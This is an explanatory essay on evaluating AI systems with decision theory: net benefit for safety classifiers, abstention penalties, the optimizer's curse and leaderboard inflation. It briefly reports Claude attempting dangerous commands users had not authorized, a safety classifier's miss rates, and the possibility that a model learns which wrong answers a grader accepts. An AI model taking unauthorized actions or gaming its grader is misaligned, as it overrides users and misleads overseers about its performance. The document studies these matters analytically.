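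The AUC doesn't depend on how bad each kind of error is or on how rare harmful cases are, so it isn't enough to decide which of two classifiers to deploy. A narrow alternative to the last example's broad classifier catches only 60% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks only 0.1% of harmless ones. If each classifier gives only a yes or a no, its ROC curve is two straight lines that meet at its one operating point, and the AUC is 0.95 for the broad classifier and 0.80 for the narrow one. Yet the narrow one is the better choice whenever a miss is less than about 140 times as bad as a false block.

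Net benefit includes the costs. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 as part of decision curve analysis, a method for deciding whether doctors should use a diagnostic test or risk model. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives a formula equivalent to

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t).

TP is the number of harmful cases caught, FP the number of harmless cases blocked, n the total number of cases and t the threshold probability. Since t = F/(F + M), the factor t/(1 − t) equals F/M, the cost of a false block as a fraction of the cost of a miss. Net benefit is therefore the number of harmful cases caught minus the number of false blocks, with each false block weighted by F/M, all divided by n. The classifier with the higher net benefit has the lower total cost.

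The table gives net benefit per million requests for the two classifiers and for blocking everything. Blocking nothing always has a net benefit of zero.

| Cost of a miss, in false blocks | Threshold t | Broad classifier | Narrow classifier | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | −1,548 | 550 | −48,950 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 451 | 590 | −8,990 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 599 | 1 |
| 50,000 | 0.002% | 949 | 600 | 980 |

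A decision curve plots these values over a range of thresholds. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* applies the method to screening for opioid misuse and counts a classifier as useful only where it beats both treating everyone and treating no one. The broad classifier fails that test in the first and last rows, despite its AUC of 0.95.

The AUC also ignores calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. The model with the higher AUC (0.67 versus 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated, so a doctor who used its probabilities could send the wrong patients for biopsy. Neither the AUC nor a calibration plot shows whether the model's better ranking outweighs its miscalibration.

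*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) notes that accuracy is a special case of net benefit. At t = 1/2, where false positives and false negatives count equally, net benefit differs from accuracy only by the share of harmless cases, which is the same for every classifier.

The main practical difficulty is that nobody knows exactly how bad each kind of error is. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* calls this impossible to measure in most applications. Plotting results over a range of thresholds helps, since one classifier may be better throughout the plausible range, but the range has to suit the problem. The opioid study used thresholds from 5%, where a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, to 50%, where it is as bad as one. A safety team that copied this range would leave out the 0.1% threshold.

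If one system makes fewer errors of both kinds than another, it is the better choice whatever the cost ratio. For example, OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

### A classifier with both error rates published

In Claude Code, Anthropic's Claude models write software and run commands for a user. By default, it used to ask the user to approve each risky command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that takes over these approvals, and gives its error rates at two operating points. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking. If it blocks a command, a slower second stage reasons about the command and can allow it.

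Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real commands from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real cases in which Claude tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorized. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless commands and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second stage added, false blocks fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%.

Neither operating point is better on both error rates, so the choice depends on how harmful each error is and how rare dangerous commands are. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage reduces total harm as long as a miss is less than about 780 times as harmful as a false block. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the limit is about 7,800 times. False blocks do little harm here because Claude usually finds another way to do the task, which favours stricter blocking, but a miss may also be no worse than a deleted file that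 the user can restore. The limits are uncertain too, because with only 52 dangerous cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

A 17% miss rate also has to be compared with what would happen without the classifier. Anthropic considers the classifier a large improvement for people who had turned approvals off, but arguably a step backwards for those who check every command carefully. In a test reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, real users approve 97% of such requests.

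Companies can also reduce the harm from blocking legitimate requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology requests because it thought that missing a dangerous one could be catastrophic. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, so users still received an answer. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the other model.

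Some users are affected much more than that average suggests. The Batch's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports independent tests in which Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% if refusals counted as failures. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later announced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related switches by about 85%. Anthropic states that the classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no detection rate from before or after the change, so outsiders can't compute its net benefit.

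### Answering or abstaining

Similarly, a language model that is unsure of an answer can either guess or abstain by replying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep stating plausible falsehoods partly because of how developers grade them. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

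Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability p of being correct therefore has an expected score of p. Even a random guess at a day of the year has about a 1 in 365 chance of being correct, so guessing never scores worse on average than abstaining. A model that abstains when uncertain will score lower than an otherwise identical one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and judging by its instructions, "I don't know" may score below an answer containing false statements.

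Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating the value of t in the question. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle value, which doesn't fit its formula.) Averaged over a benchmark, this score is the same as net benefit, with correct answers in place of harmful requests caught and wrong answers in place of false blocks. Ordinary accuracy corresponds to t = 0, which suits someone for whom a wrong answer is no worse than none. A programmer who can test each suggestion in seconds may be close to that position, but a patient asking about a dose is not.

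The penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on a set of factual questions, scored as correct answers minus wrong ones, which is a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5). Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below the older Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. It abstained less often and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Accuracy alone would therefore favour Mythos 5.1, while a penalty well above 1 would favour Mythos 5.

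### Objections to the penalty

Kalai and colleagues accept that t would ideally be chosen so that the penalty reflects real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm varies with the question, the application and the user. They suggest that even an arbitrary t is acceptable if the question states it, because a model can then adapt to each value. This may be true of a model that adapts well, but results from a benchmark that uses only t = 0.75 are still of little use to someone who needs 99% confidence.

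In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing a threshold by training a model to give a numerical confidence with each answer, so that users can apply their own. The reward combines a point for correctness with a Brier score for the confidence. The paper reports that this improves both accuracy and calibration, whereas training on correctness alone often makes calibration worse. However, users must read a number and act on it, which many people don't want to do when using a chatbot.

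Grading errors weaken the penalty for wrong answers. The language models that several benchmarks use as graders sometimes accept wrong answers that are stated confidently. If a grader accepts a fifth of wrong answers, guessing with t = 0.75 becomes worthwhile at a confidence of about 0.69 instead of 0.75. This shift is fairly small, but a model could learn during training which kinds of wrong answer the grader accepts, and that would make it larger.

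The three categories of correct, wrong and "I don't know" are also crude. A biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is entirely invented. A model can also express doubt by leaving out a detail or asking what the user meant, and a grader has to fit these replies into one of the categories. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme is crude but defend it as an improvement on having only two categories.

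A deeper objection is that a model may be unable to tell when its confidence is above t. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that current grading rewards guessing, but lists other causes of overconfidence, including that models have no mechanism for distinguishing missing knowledge from an ambiguous question. If that is right, penalties could make a model abstain more often without making it abstain on the right questions. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is correct, so the problem may be partly due to training.

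Abstention is more useful when the signal that triggers it predicts errors well. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had a small judge score each answer eight times and tested whether disagreement among the scores could be used to decide when to hand a case to a larger model. Disagreement predicted the small judge's mistakes with an AUC of only 0.60. They tried three ways of using it and recommended none, because averaging repeated scores and adding a one-sentence criterion to the prompt gave better accuracy for the money.

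## The optimizer's curse

A safety classifier compares each score with a fixed threshold, but many other decisions involve choosing the option with the highest estimate. That option tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if none of the estimates is too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proved that it follows from the selection alone.

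### The theorem

As before, option i is worth v(i) and has the estimate v̂(i), b is the best option, and k is the one with the highest estimate. Suppose the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each v̂(i) equals v(i) on average. The theorem is

E[v̂(k) − v(k)] ≥ 0.

On average, then, the chosen option is worth no more than its estimate. Smith and Winkler call the average shortfall the expected disappointment. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a proof that fits on one line:

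v̂(k) − v(k) ≥ v̂(k) − v(b) ≥ v̂(b) − v(b).

The first inequality holds because b is worth at least as much as k, and the second because k has the highest estimate. The last expression averages zero because the estimate of b is unbiased, so the first expression can't be negative on average. If one option is better than all the others, the expected disappointment is zero only when the decision maker always picks it. The proof doesn't need normal errors, equal noise or independent estimates.

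The disappointment can be large. Suppose ten options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate is normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any one estimate has a 16% chance of exceeding 1, but there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten does. The highest estimate averages about 1.54 with ten options, 0.85 with three and about 2.5 with a hundred. The same arithmetic applies to oil fields, drugs and prompts compared on a benchmark.

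Errors that the options share inflate the winning estimate less than independent errors do. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say 1. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winning estimate is 0.5 too high on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the winning estimate is right on average. If they always err in opposite directions, it is always 1 too high.

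The effect remains when averaged over many decisions. The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) describes a decision maker who faces one of many situations, each with two options, and wants to know the value of choosing well in all of them. If the options in every pair are equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average winning estimate is 0.56 too high, whether there are ten situations or a million. Gelman and two colleagues studied this problem independently and published their paper a year after Smith and Winkler's.

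The basic observation predates Smith and Winkler, who took the term "postdecision surprise" from Harrison and March. In 1984, Harrison and March used it for the gap between what a decision maker expected and what happened. Petroleum engineers had already described the winner's curse in auctions in 1971, to explain why oil companies had earned so little from offshore leases. When several companies bid for the same field, the one that most overestimates how much oil it holds tends to win.

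The optimizer's curse is mathematically similar to the winner's curse, but it concerns one decision maker's estimates of several options rather than rival bidders' estimates of one item. Bidders who ignore the winner's curse may overpay, which they can avoid by bidding less. A decision maker may still choose the best available option despite ignoring the optimizer's curse. Many recent papers use "winner's curse" for both.

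### Inflated estimates and wrong choices

With ten worthless options, the winning estimate is far too high, but the regret is zero because no other choice would have been better. Disappointment and regret can move in opposite directions. In another of Smith and Winkler's examples, three options have true values a fixed distance apart, and the noise again has a standard deviation of 1.

| Distance between neighbouring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the top option | Expected regret |
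|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.05 |

The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their article, which had understated them because of a simulation error. At a distance of 1, for example, the original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54. The regret figures follow from the same assumptions.

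Disappointment is greatest when the options are identical and falls steadily as the differences between them grow. Regret is zero when the options are identical, rises as they begin to differ, and falls again once the differences are large enough to detect easily. A developer who finds that a chosen model performs worse than estimated therefore can't conclude that another model would have been better.

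### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as one piece of evidence and combine it with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the option's value before anyone has seen the estimate. They describe this as "disciplined skepticism". If the prior is normal with mean m and variance τ², and the noise is normal with variance s², the expected value of an option given its estimate is

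m + w × (v̂ − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

This pulls the estimate towards the prior mean, and more strongly when the estimate is noisy, which is why statisticians call it shrinkage.

Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 25. The first option has an estimate of 10 with a noise standard deviation of 1. Its weight w is 25/26, so the estimate shrinks to 9.6. The second has an estimate of 12 with a noise standard deviation of 10. Its weight is 25/125, so the estimate shrinks to 2.4. Someone who picks the higher raw estimate chooses the second option and loses about 7.2 in expected value.

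If every option has the same prior and the same noise, w is the same for all of them. Shrinkage then lowers the winning estimate without changing which option wins. It can change the decision only when some estimates are noisier than others or when the options have different priors.

After shrinkage, a decision maker with the right prior expects no disappointment. The shrunken estimate is the option's expected value given all the data. The same data determine which option is chosen, so knowing that an option was chosen doesn't change its expected value.

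### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy by asking where the probability distributions come from. In the example of the ten worthless options, a prior with mean 0 and variance 25 would shrink the average winning estimate only from 1.54 to 1.48. A variance of 1 would halve the original 1.54, and only a variance of 0 would remove the error. None of these priors is unreasonable in itself, but the first poorly describes options that are all alike.

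The prior can also determine which option is better. In the example with estimates of 10 and 12, the second option becomes the better choice if the prior standard deviation is above about 22 instead of 5. The same happens if the standard deviation stays at 5 but the prior mean is above about 9.5, because the noisy estimate then shrinks towards a high value.

One answer is to estimate the prior from the options themselves, an approach called empirical Bayes. It shrinks each estimate towards the average of all of them and infers τ² from how much more they vary than noise alone would explain. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) notes that this works best with many options that plausibly come from a common distribution. With two options and a noise standard deviation of 1 for each, the paper's formula takes half the squared gap between the estimates and subtracts 1 to get τ², or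 sets τ² to zero if the result is negative. A gap of 2 gives a τ² of 1 and shrinks both estimates halfway to their average. A gap of 1 gives a τ² of zero, so the method treats the two options as equal. Shrinking towards the average can also underestimate an option that really is far better than the rest.

Ben-Haim prefers a method that needs no prior. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value and chooses the option whose estimate could be too high by the most standard deviations before its true value fell below that minimum. If the minimum is 5, the option with an estimate of 10 has a margin of 5 standard deviations and the one with an estimate of 12 has a margin of only 0.7, so the decision maker chooses the first. If the minimum is above about 9.8, the decision maker chooses the second. The choice depends on the minimum instead of a prior. The minimum may be easier to justify if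 there is a real requirement to meet, but otherwise it is just as arbitrary.

Using either method also requires knowing how noisy each estimate is. A reward model normally produces a single score with no indication of its noise, so a developer who wants to shrink the scores must estimate the noise separately, for example from the disagreement among several reward models.

### Evaluating decisions with the model that made them

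The theorem concerns estimates that are right on average before selection, but real predictors also have systematic errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies the use of a predictive model both to choose decisions and to calculate how much they will help, which it calls model-based evaluation. This is tempting because past data show only the results of the actions people took, so a model has to predict the results of the others. Scoring a language model's answers with the reward model used to train it is similar, but training also pushes the answers towards the reward model's errors.

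Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of papers in *Management Science*, a leading journal in the field, to find out how common model-based evaluation is. Their keywords matched 875 papers. They used GPT-5.2 to screen the titles and abstracts, then checked the 111 papers it selected by hand. They kept 55 papers that estimated a model from data, optimized a decision with it and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 relied on model-based evaluation, and 35 used exactly the same model to choose the decisions and to evaluate them.

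Twenty-five of the 53 papers defended their results by citing the model's accuracy, 19 cited its stability, and seven cited its calibration. Only five tried to correct for the curse. Nine reported confidence intervals, but none of the intervals accounted for the optimization. The survey covers one journal and doesn't estimate how many of the reported gains are false, since a gain reported using a flawed method can still be real.

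Bastani and colleagues group the usual justifications into four.

- The model is accurate on held-out data, stable when retrained on other samples, and well calibrated.
- The past data come from random assignment, so the people who received each action are comparable.
- The model is well specified, so it can represent the truth.
- The researchers split the sample, using one part to choose the decisions and another to train a separate model that evaluates them.

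Together these seem convincing. An accurate model trained on randomized data should have little bias, and a separate evaluation model should not repeat the chance errors that the first one made. The weakness is in what "accurate" refers to. If q(x, a) is the true expected result of action a for person x, and q̂(x, a) is the evaluation model's prediction, then with a split sample

expected reported value − true value = the average of q̂(x, a) − q(x, a) over the actions that the new policy chooses.

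Held-out accuracy averages a model's errors over the actions in the past data. If the new policy favours actions that were rare in that data, the model may be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about most of the actions the policy takes.

### Two cases where the usual checks fail

Bastani and colleagues' first construction uses a misspecified model. An action t can be any number from 0 to 1, like the dose of a drug. The benefit rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to its maximum at t₀, then falls linearly to 0 at t = 1. A researcher has unlimited data from doses chosen at random and fits a straight line through the origin.

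Suppose t₀ is 0.99 and the maximum benefit is 1. The fitted line has a slope of 0.995 and explains about 96% of the variation in the data. The line keeps rising, so the researcher chooses a dose of 1 and expects a benefit of 0.995, but the true benefit at that dose is zero. Splitting the sample would not correct the error, because with unlimited data both halves produce the same line.

The model is well calibrated by the usual check, which groups similar predictions. For the top tenth of doses, the average prediction is 0.945 and the average benefit is 0.909, and few people would reject a model over that gap. But it isn't calibrated at every value, since its prediction at a dose of 1 is as wrong as it could be. Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden drop is unlikely with a single dose. They argue that a model with many inputs has many more small regions where it can be wrong, and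 the optimizer searches all of them.

The second construction meets all four conditions, including a well-specified model. Refugees can go to location A or location B. Each refugee has a characteristic x, normally distributed around 0, and an expected outcome of b × x in either location. Past assignment was random, but nearly everyone went to B.

The model has one term for x and another for x among people in B. Since almost everyone in the data is in B, the two terms are almost identical, and the data can't show how much of the effect belongs to each. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients to prevent overfitting, splits the effect evenly. The model then predicts b × x in B, which is correct, but only half of that in A.

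With b = 1, a refugee with x = −1 has an expected outcome of −1 in either place. The model predicts −1 in B and −0.5 in A, so the policy sends this refugee to A, along with everyone else whose x is negative. The model's predictions imply an average gain of about 0.2b over sending everyone to B, but the real gain is zero. A second model trained on separate data splits the effect in the same way, so its predictions show the same false gain.

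This policy has no regret, because both locations are equally good for everyone, but an agency might spend a lot of money to adopt it. The error disappears with enough data if the share of people sent to A stays fixed. In Bastani and colleagues' proof, that share can shrink as the data grow. A shrinking share may be realistic for a rare action, but more data can still correct the error if enough of them concern that action.

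### The refugee-matching simulation

Resettlement agencies assign refugees to cities. Bansak and others (2018) and Ahani and others (2021) proposed basing these assignments on predictions of where each refugee is most likely to find work. They used model-based evaluation to estimate that this would raise employment by 22% to 75%. Agencies in several countries have since used such systems for thousands of placements.

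Bastani and colleagues simulated the American version of the problem, with the same kinds of refugees and 43 locations. They set each refugee's chance of employment to half a personal effect plus half a location effect. Some people were more employable and some cities had more jobs, but no city suited one kind of refugee better than another. As long as every location was full, every assignment gave the same expected employment. For example, if two refugees have personal effects of 0.2 and 0.6 and two cities with one place each have effects of 0.1 and 0.5, the expected number employed is 0.7 under both possible assignments.

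Each simulation trained a model on data from 33,000 refugees, used it to assign another 1,000 to locations, and estimated from its predictions how much employment would rise. With the 2018 paper's method, which fits a separate set of boosted decision trees for each location, the estimated gain was around 60%. The estimated gains were smaller with two other types of model, a penalized logistic regression and a collection of "honest" random forests. In other versions of the simulation, those two were worse than the boosted trees.

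They then evaluated the assignments with models trained on resampled versions of the training data, as Ahani and others had done. This removed none of the error for the logistic regression and only part of it for the boosted trees. For the random forests, it removed most of the error in this simulation but not in some other versions. Bastani and colleagues stress that these results don't prove that the real systems are ineffective. No real gain was possible in the simulation, so it tests only whether the method estimates a gain where none exists.

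### Inverse probability weighting

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) avoids predicting the results of actions that nobody took. It looks only at people who happened to receive the action that the new policy recommends, and gives each a weight of one divided by the probability p of receiving it. For N people, the estimated average outcome is

(1/N) × the sum of Y/p over the people whose past action matches the recommendation,

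where Y is the observed outcome. If someone had a 1 in 43 chance of going to the recommended city, that person's outcome enters the sum 1 time in 43 and counts 43 times when it does. On average everyone counts once, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the predictive model is.

This requires knowing the probability that each action would be chosen, and that probability must have been above zero for every action the policy recommends. The evaluation data must also be separate from the data used to choose the policy, or the optimizer's curse will again inflate the policy's estimated value.

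The drawback is that the estimate has high variance. If 1,000 refugees had been equally likely to go to any of 43 cities, only about 23 would have gone to the city recommended for them. Each of those who found a job would add 4.3 percentage points to the estimated employment rate. If the true rate is 34%, the standard error is about 12 points, so even a real gain of 10 points would be hard to detect.

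Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) reduces the variance by starting from a model's predictions and using the matching cases to correct them:

AIPW estimate = the average of q̂(x, recommended action) + (Y − q̂(x, past action))/p,

where the second term counts as zero for people whose past action doesn't match. If the probabilities are right, the correction cancels the model's bias on average, so a bad model makes the estimate noisier but not systematically too high.

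Bastani and colleagues consider the curse most dangerous with a medium amount of data. With little data, the model is visibly unreliable, and with a lot, IPW is precise enough to show whether the model's estimates are right. In between, the model looks accurate and its estimates are stable, but IPW, though unbiased, is too noisy to reveal their errors. Bastani and colleagues suggest choosing policies differently, for example by looking for gains that an unbiased test can confirm, or by grouping similar actions. Other researchers keep the new policy close to the old one with a penalty such as the KL divergence, which developers also use when training language models.

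### A reply with real data

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the refugee-matching researchers before publishing it. In response, *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) applies IPW and AIPW to real placements, first to the data and assignments from the 2018 paper and then to a newer set with different models. The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The actual employment rate was about 34% in both sets.

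| Method | 2018 data and assignments | Newer data and models |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| IPW | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| AIPW | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

The model-based gains are close to the others and not consistently higher. When Bansak and colleagues pooled the smallest locations in the 2018 data to reduce variance, the gains were 17.7 points with IPW and 14.6 with AIPW, and neither interval included zero.

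They suggest that their models avoided the curse because their estimates were conservative. Boosted trees have several built-in limits on extreme predictions, and the newer models are Bayesian, so they already shrink their estimates. If a model underestimates how much the best city differs from the others, the true gain could even be larger than the reported one. They note that the protection in the Bayesian models is only as good as the prior.

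Bansak and colleagues conclude that the curse did not drive the original results. The evidence favours a real gain, but the intervals are too wide to rule out substantial exaggeration. If the true gain in the 2018 data were 8 points instead of 13, all the estimates in the table's first column would still be unsurprising. The estimates also come from the same refugees, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between separate trials would be. Both papers can be right, because the same kind of evaluation can produce a large spurious gain in one setting and be roughly correct in another, and we can't tell which has happened from the model's accuracy.

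### Correcting the estimate or improving the choice

Berman and colleagues study a simpler problem, in which a company randomly assigns people to several treatments and adopts the one with the highest average. Here the averages are unbiased, so corrections for noise can work. But a company may want an accurate forecast for the winner, or it may just want to pick the best treatment, and different methods suit the two aims. They define two versions of the curse and relate them to regret:

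- selective curse = v̂(k) − v(k), the winner's estimate minus its own true value,
- global curse = v̂(k) − v(b), the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best treatment,
- regret = v(b) − v(k) = selective curse − global curse.

If the best treatment is worth 10 and the company picks one worth 9 with an estimate of 10.5, the selective curse is 1.5, the global curse is 0.5 and the regret is 1. Subtracting 1.5 from the estimate would make the forecast right, but the company would still lose 1 by using the wrong treatment.

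Sample splitting improves the forecast at the expense of the choice. The company picks the winner on one half of the data and estimates its value on the other half, which removes the selective curse but leaves less data for picking the winner. For two treatments whose true averages differ by g, with n people each and individual outcomes that have standard deviation σ, the expected regret is

g × Φ(−g / (σ√(2/n))),

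where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose g is 0.2, σ is 1 and n is 50. Using all the data, the company picks the worse treatment 16% of the time, for an expected regret of 0.032, and overestimates the winner by 0.048 on average. Splitting the data removes the overestimate, but the company now picks the worse treatment 24% of the time, and the expected regret rises to 0.048.

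Other methods correct the forecast without changing the choice. A bootstrap correction draws new samples from the data, repeats the selection in each, and measures how far the winners' averages exceed the same treatments' averages in the original data. The company then subtracts the typical excess from its estimate. It still uses all the data to pick the winner, so its regret stays the same. The standard bootstrap is unreliable when treatments are nearly tied, which is also when the curse is worst. Modified versions depend on settings that are hard to choose. Conditional inference corrects the winner's estimate using its distribution given that the treatment won. Near a tie, the resulting confidence intervals can become infinitely long, so a hybrid version limits their length.

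In simulations, Berman and colleagues found no method that was best for every purpose. Cross-fitting, which splits the data in half, swaps the roles of the halves and averages the results, was good at removing bias when treatments were similar. When one treatment was clearly better, the uncorrected average did best. Picking the highest average was the best method for minimizing regret throughout. In a simulation based on experiments from Optimizely, a commercial testing platform, cross-fitting gave the least biased forecast for the winner, and shrinkage gave the smallest squared error.

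Correcting the bias can also make a decision harder. A company that already has a good treatment needs to know whether a new one is better by enough to justify switching. Removing bias usually adds variance, so the corrected estimate may be too uncertain to support a switch that would be worthwhile.

The advice to pick the highest average applies only when the treatments have similar noise. With estimates of 10 ± 1 and 12 ± 10, shrinkage improved both the forecast and the choice. A correction can also improve the choice when something besides unequal noise inflates some estimates more than others. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) gives a formula for the optimism of a whole decision procedure, such as a method for building investment portfolios. The formula extends the Akaike Information Criterion, a standard way of penalizing statistical models for using more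 parameters.

One test involved choosing how cautious a portfolio of 40 assets should be, given 100 past observations. The least cautious method minimizes the cost on past data, so it always looks best there. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly builds the portfolio from four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest, made the portfolios look worse than they were because each was built from less data. The new formula was accurate enough to identify the best level of caution. Leaving out one observation at a time performed about as well but took much more computation, since it requires a new portfolio for each observation.

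Investors can calculate what any portfolio would have earned from past returns, so the formula only has to correct for a small sample. It would not fix the problem in the refugee simulation, where the data don't include how the same person would have fared in another city.

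## Choosing models and prompts by benchmark score

Choosing by benchmark score is more like the portfolio problem than the refugee problem, because a developer can test every model on every question. Most of the remaining error is sampling noise, since a benchmark contains only a few of the questions that users might ask. A developer who keeps the best-scoring of twenty checkpoints, fifty prompts or several leaderboard submissions tends to keep a lucky one, so its score is too high on average, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

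### How noisy a benchmark score is

Suppose a model would answer a share p of all questions of some kind correctly. Its score on N randomly chosen questions has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N).

If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its score on a benchmark of 400 independent questions has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. If ten models all have this true accuracy and their errors are independent, the highest score averages about 73.5%. The winner leads the runner-up by 1.2 points on average, although no model is better than any other.

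Real models tend to fail on the same hard questions, and this shared error doesn't affect their ranking. If exactly one of two equally accurate models is right on a share d of the N questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(d/N). With d = 0.2 this is 2.2 points, compared with 3.2 for independent errors. The highest of the ten scores then averages 72.4%, and its average lead over the second-highest is about 0.85 points, or three to four questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends comparing models question by question because the shared error then cancels out, which adds precision without further testing.

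Many benchmarks have too few items to reliably detect the score gaps between the systems they compare. *PolyRoute* (2026) is a multilingual benchmark with 322 test items, and its top five fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of them on average. With a 1% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the smallest detectable gap is 3.42 × √(d/N), or 3.6 points, where d is the rate of disagreement and N is the number of items. The largest gap among the five is 2.8 points. Detecting a 1-point gap at the same rate of disagreement would take about 4,200 items.

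*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a leaderboard of K models displays up to K(K − 1)/2 comparisons at once, and that correcting for this raises the number of questions needed to detect a given difference. On *PolyRoute*, 55 of 78 model pairs differ significantly when each is tested alone, and 48 still do after a correction for the number of pairs.

### Correcting the top of a leaderboard

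Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much leaderboards overstate their top scores. They use a bootstrap correction in which each resample contains only m of the N tasks. For each resample, they take the top model's score and subtract that model's score on the full benchmark. The average difference, multiplied by √(m/N), is the estimated inflation for first place. The same resamples give an estimate for every other place.

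An ordinary bootstrap would draw as many tasks as the benchmark contains (m = N). It treats the observed gaps between models as real, so it underestimates how easily two equally good models could swap ranks. Drawing fewer tasks increases the noise but leaves the observed gaps the same. Xu and colleagues prove that their correction removes the main part of the bias as N grows, provided m/N shrinks to zero and the models fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between groups. They call the second condition an idealization. The first is also far from true in practice, because they draw 268 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which makes the noise only about 1.4 times as large. However, smaller resamples gave similar corrections.

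They tested the correction on 14 benchmarks by ranking the models on half the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. Averaged over 200 such splits, the top-ranked model's score was off by 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. In a simulated benchmark with known true abilities, the correction cut the winner's average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21, but it reduced the typical error (the root mean square) only from 1.97 to 1.55. The typical error fell less because the correction removes the average effect of selection but doesn't adjust for how much luck contributed to a particular winner's score.

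The table shows the leading entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, as of February 2026. Each entry combines a language model with the software that runs it as an agent. Both leaders used Claude 4.5 Opus.

| Place | Score | Corrected score | Range of places (80% of resamples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (tied) | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1–6 |
| 3 | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1–7 |
| 4 | 77.4% | 76.7% | 2–13 |
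| 5–7 (tied) | 76.8% | 76.2% | 3–15 or 3–16 |

The correction leaves these entries in the same order but cuts the leaders' advantage over third place from 0.4 points to 0.1. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third entry in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put 13 of the 173 entries in the leading group, or 29 if the ranges cover 99% of resamples instead of 80%.

During 2025 the record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. None of the seven is strong evidence of progress by itself, though they may still be real, since luck had probably inflated the earlier records too.

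The correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points on the other benchmarks. The largest correction was on an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks, where 19 of 81 models were in the leading group. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks, so reducing it from 0.9 points to 0.1 on SWE-bench Verified would take about 40,000 tasks.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

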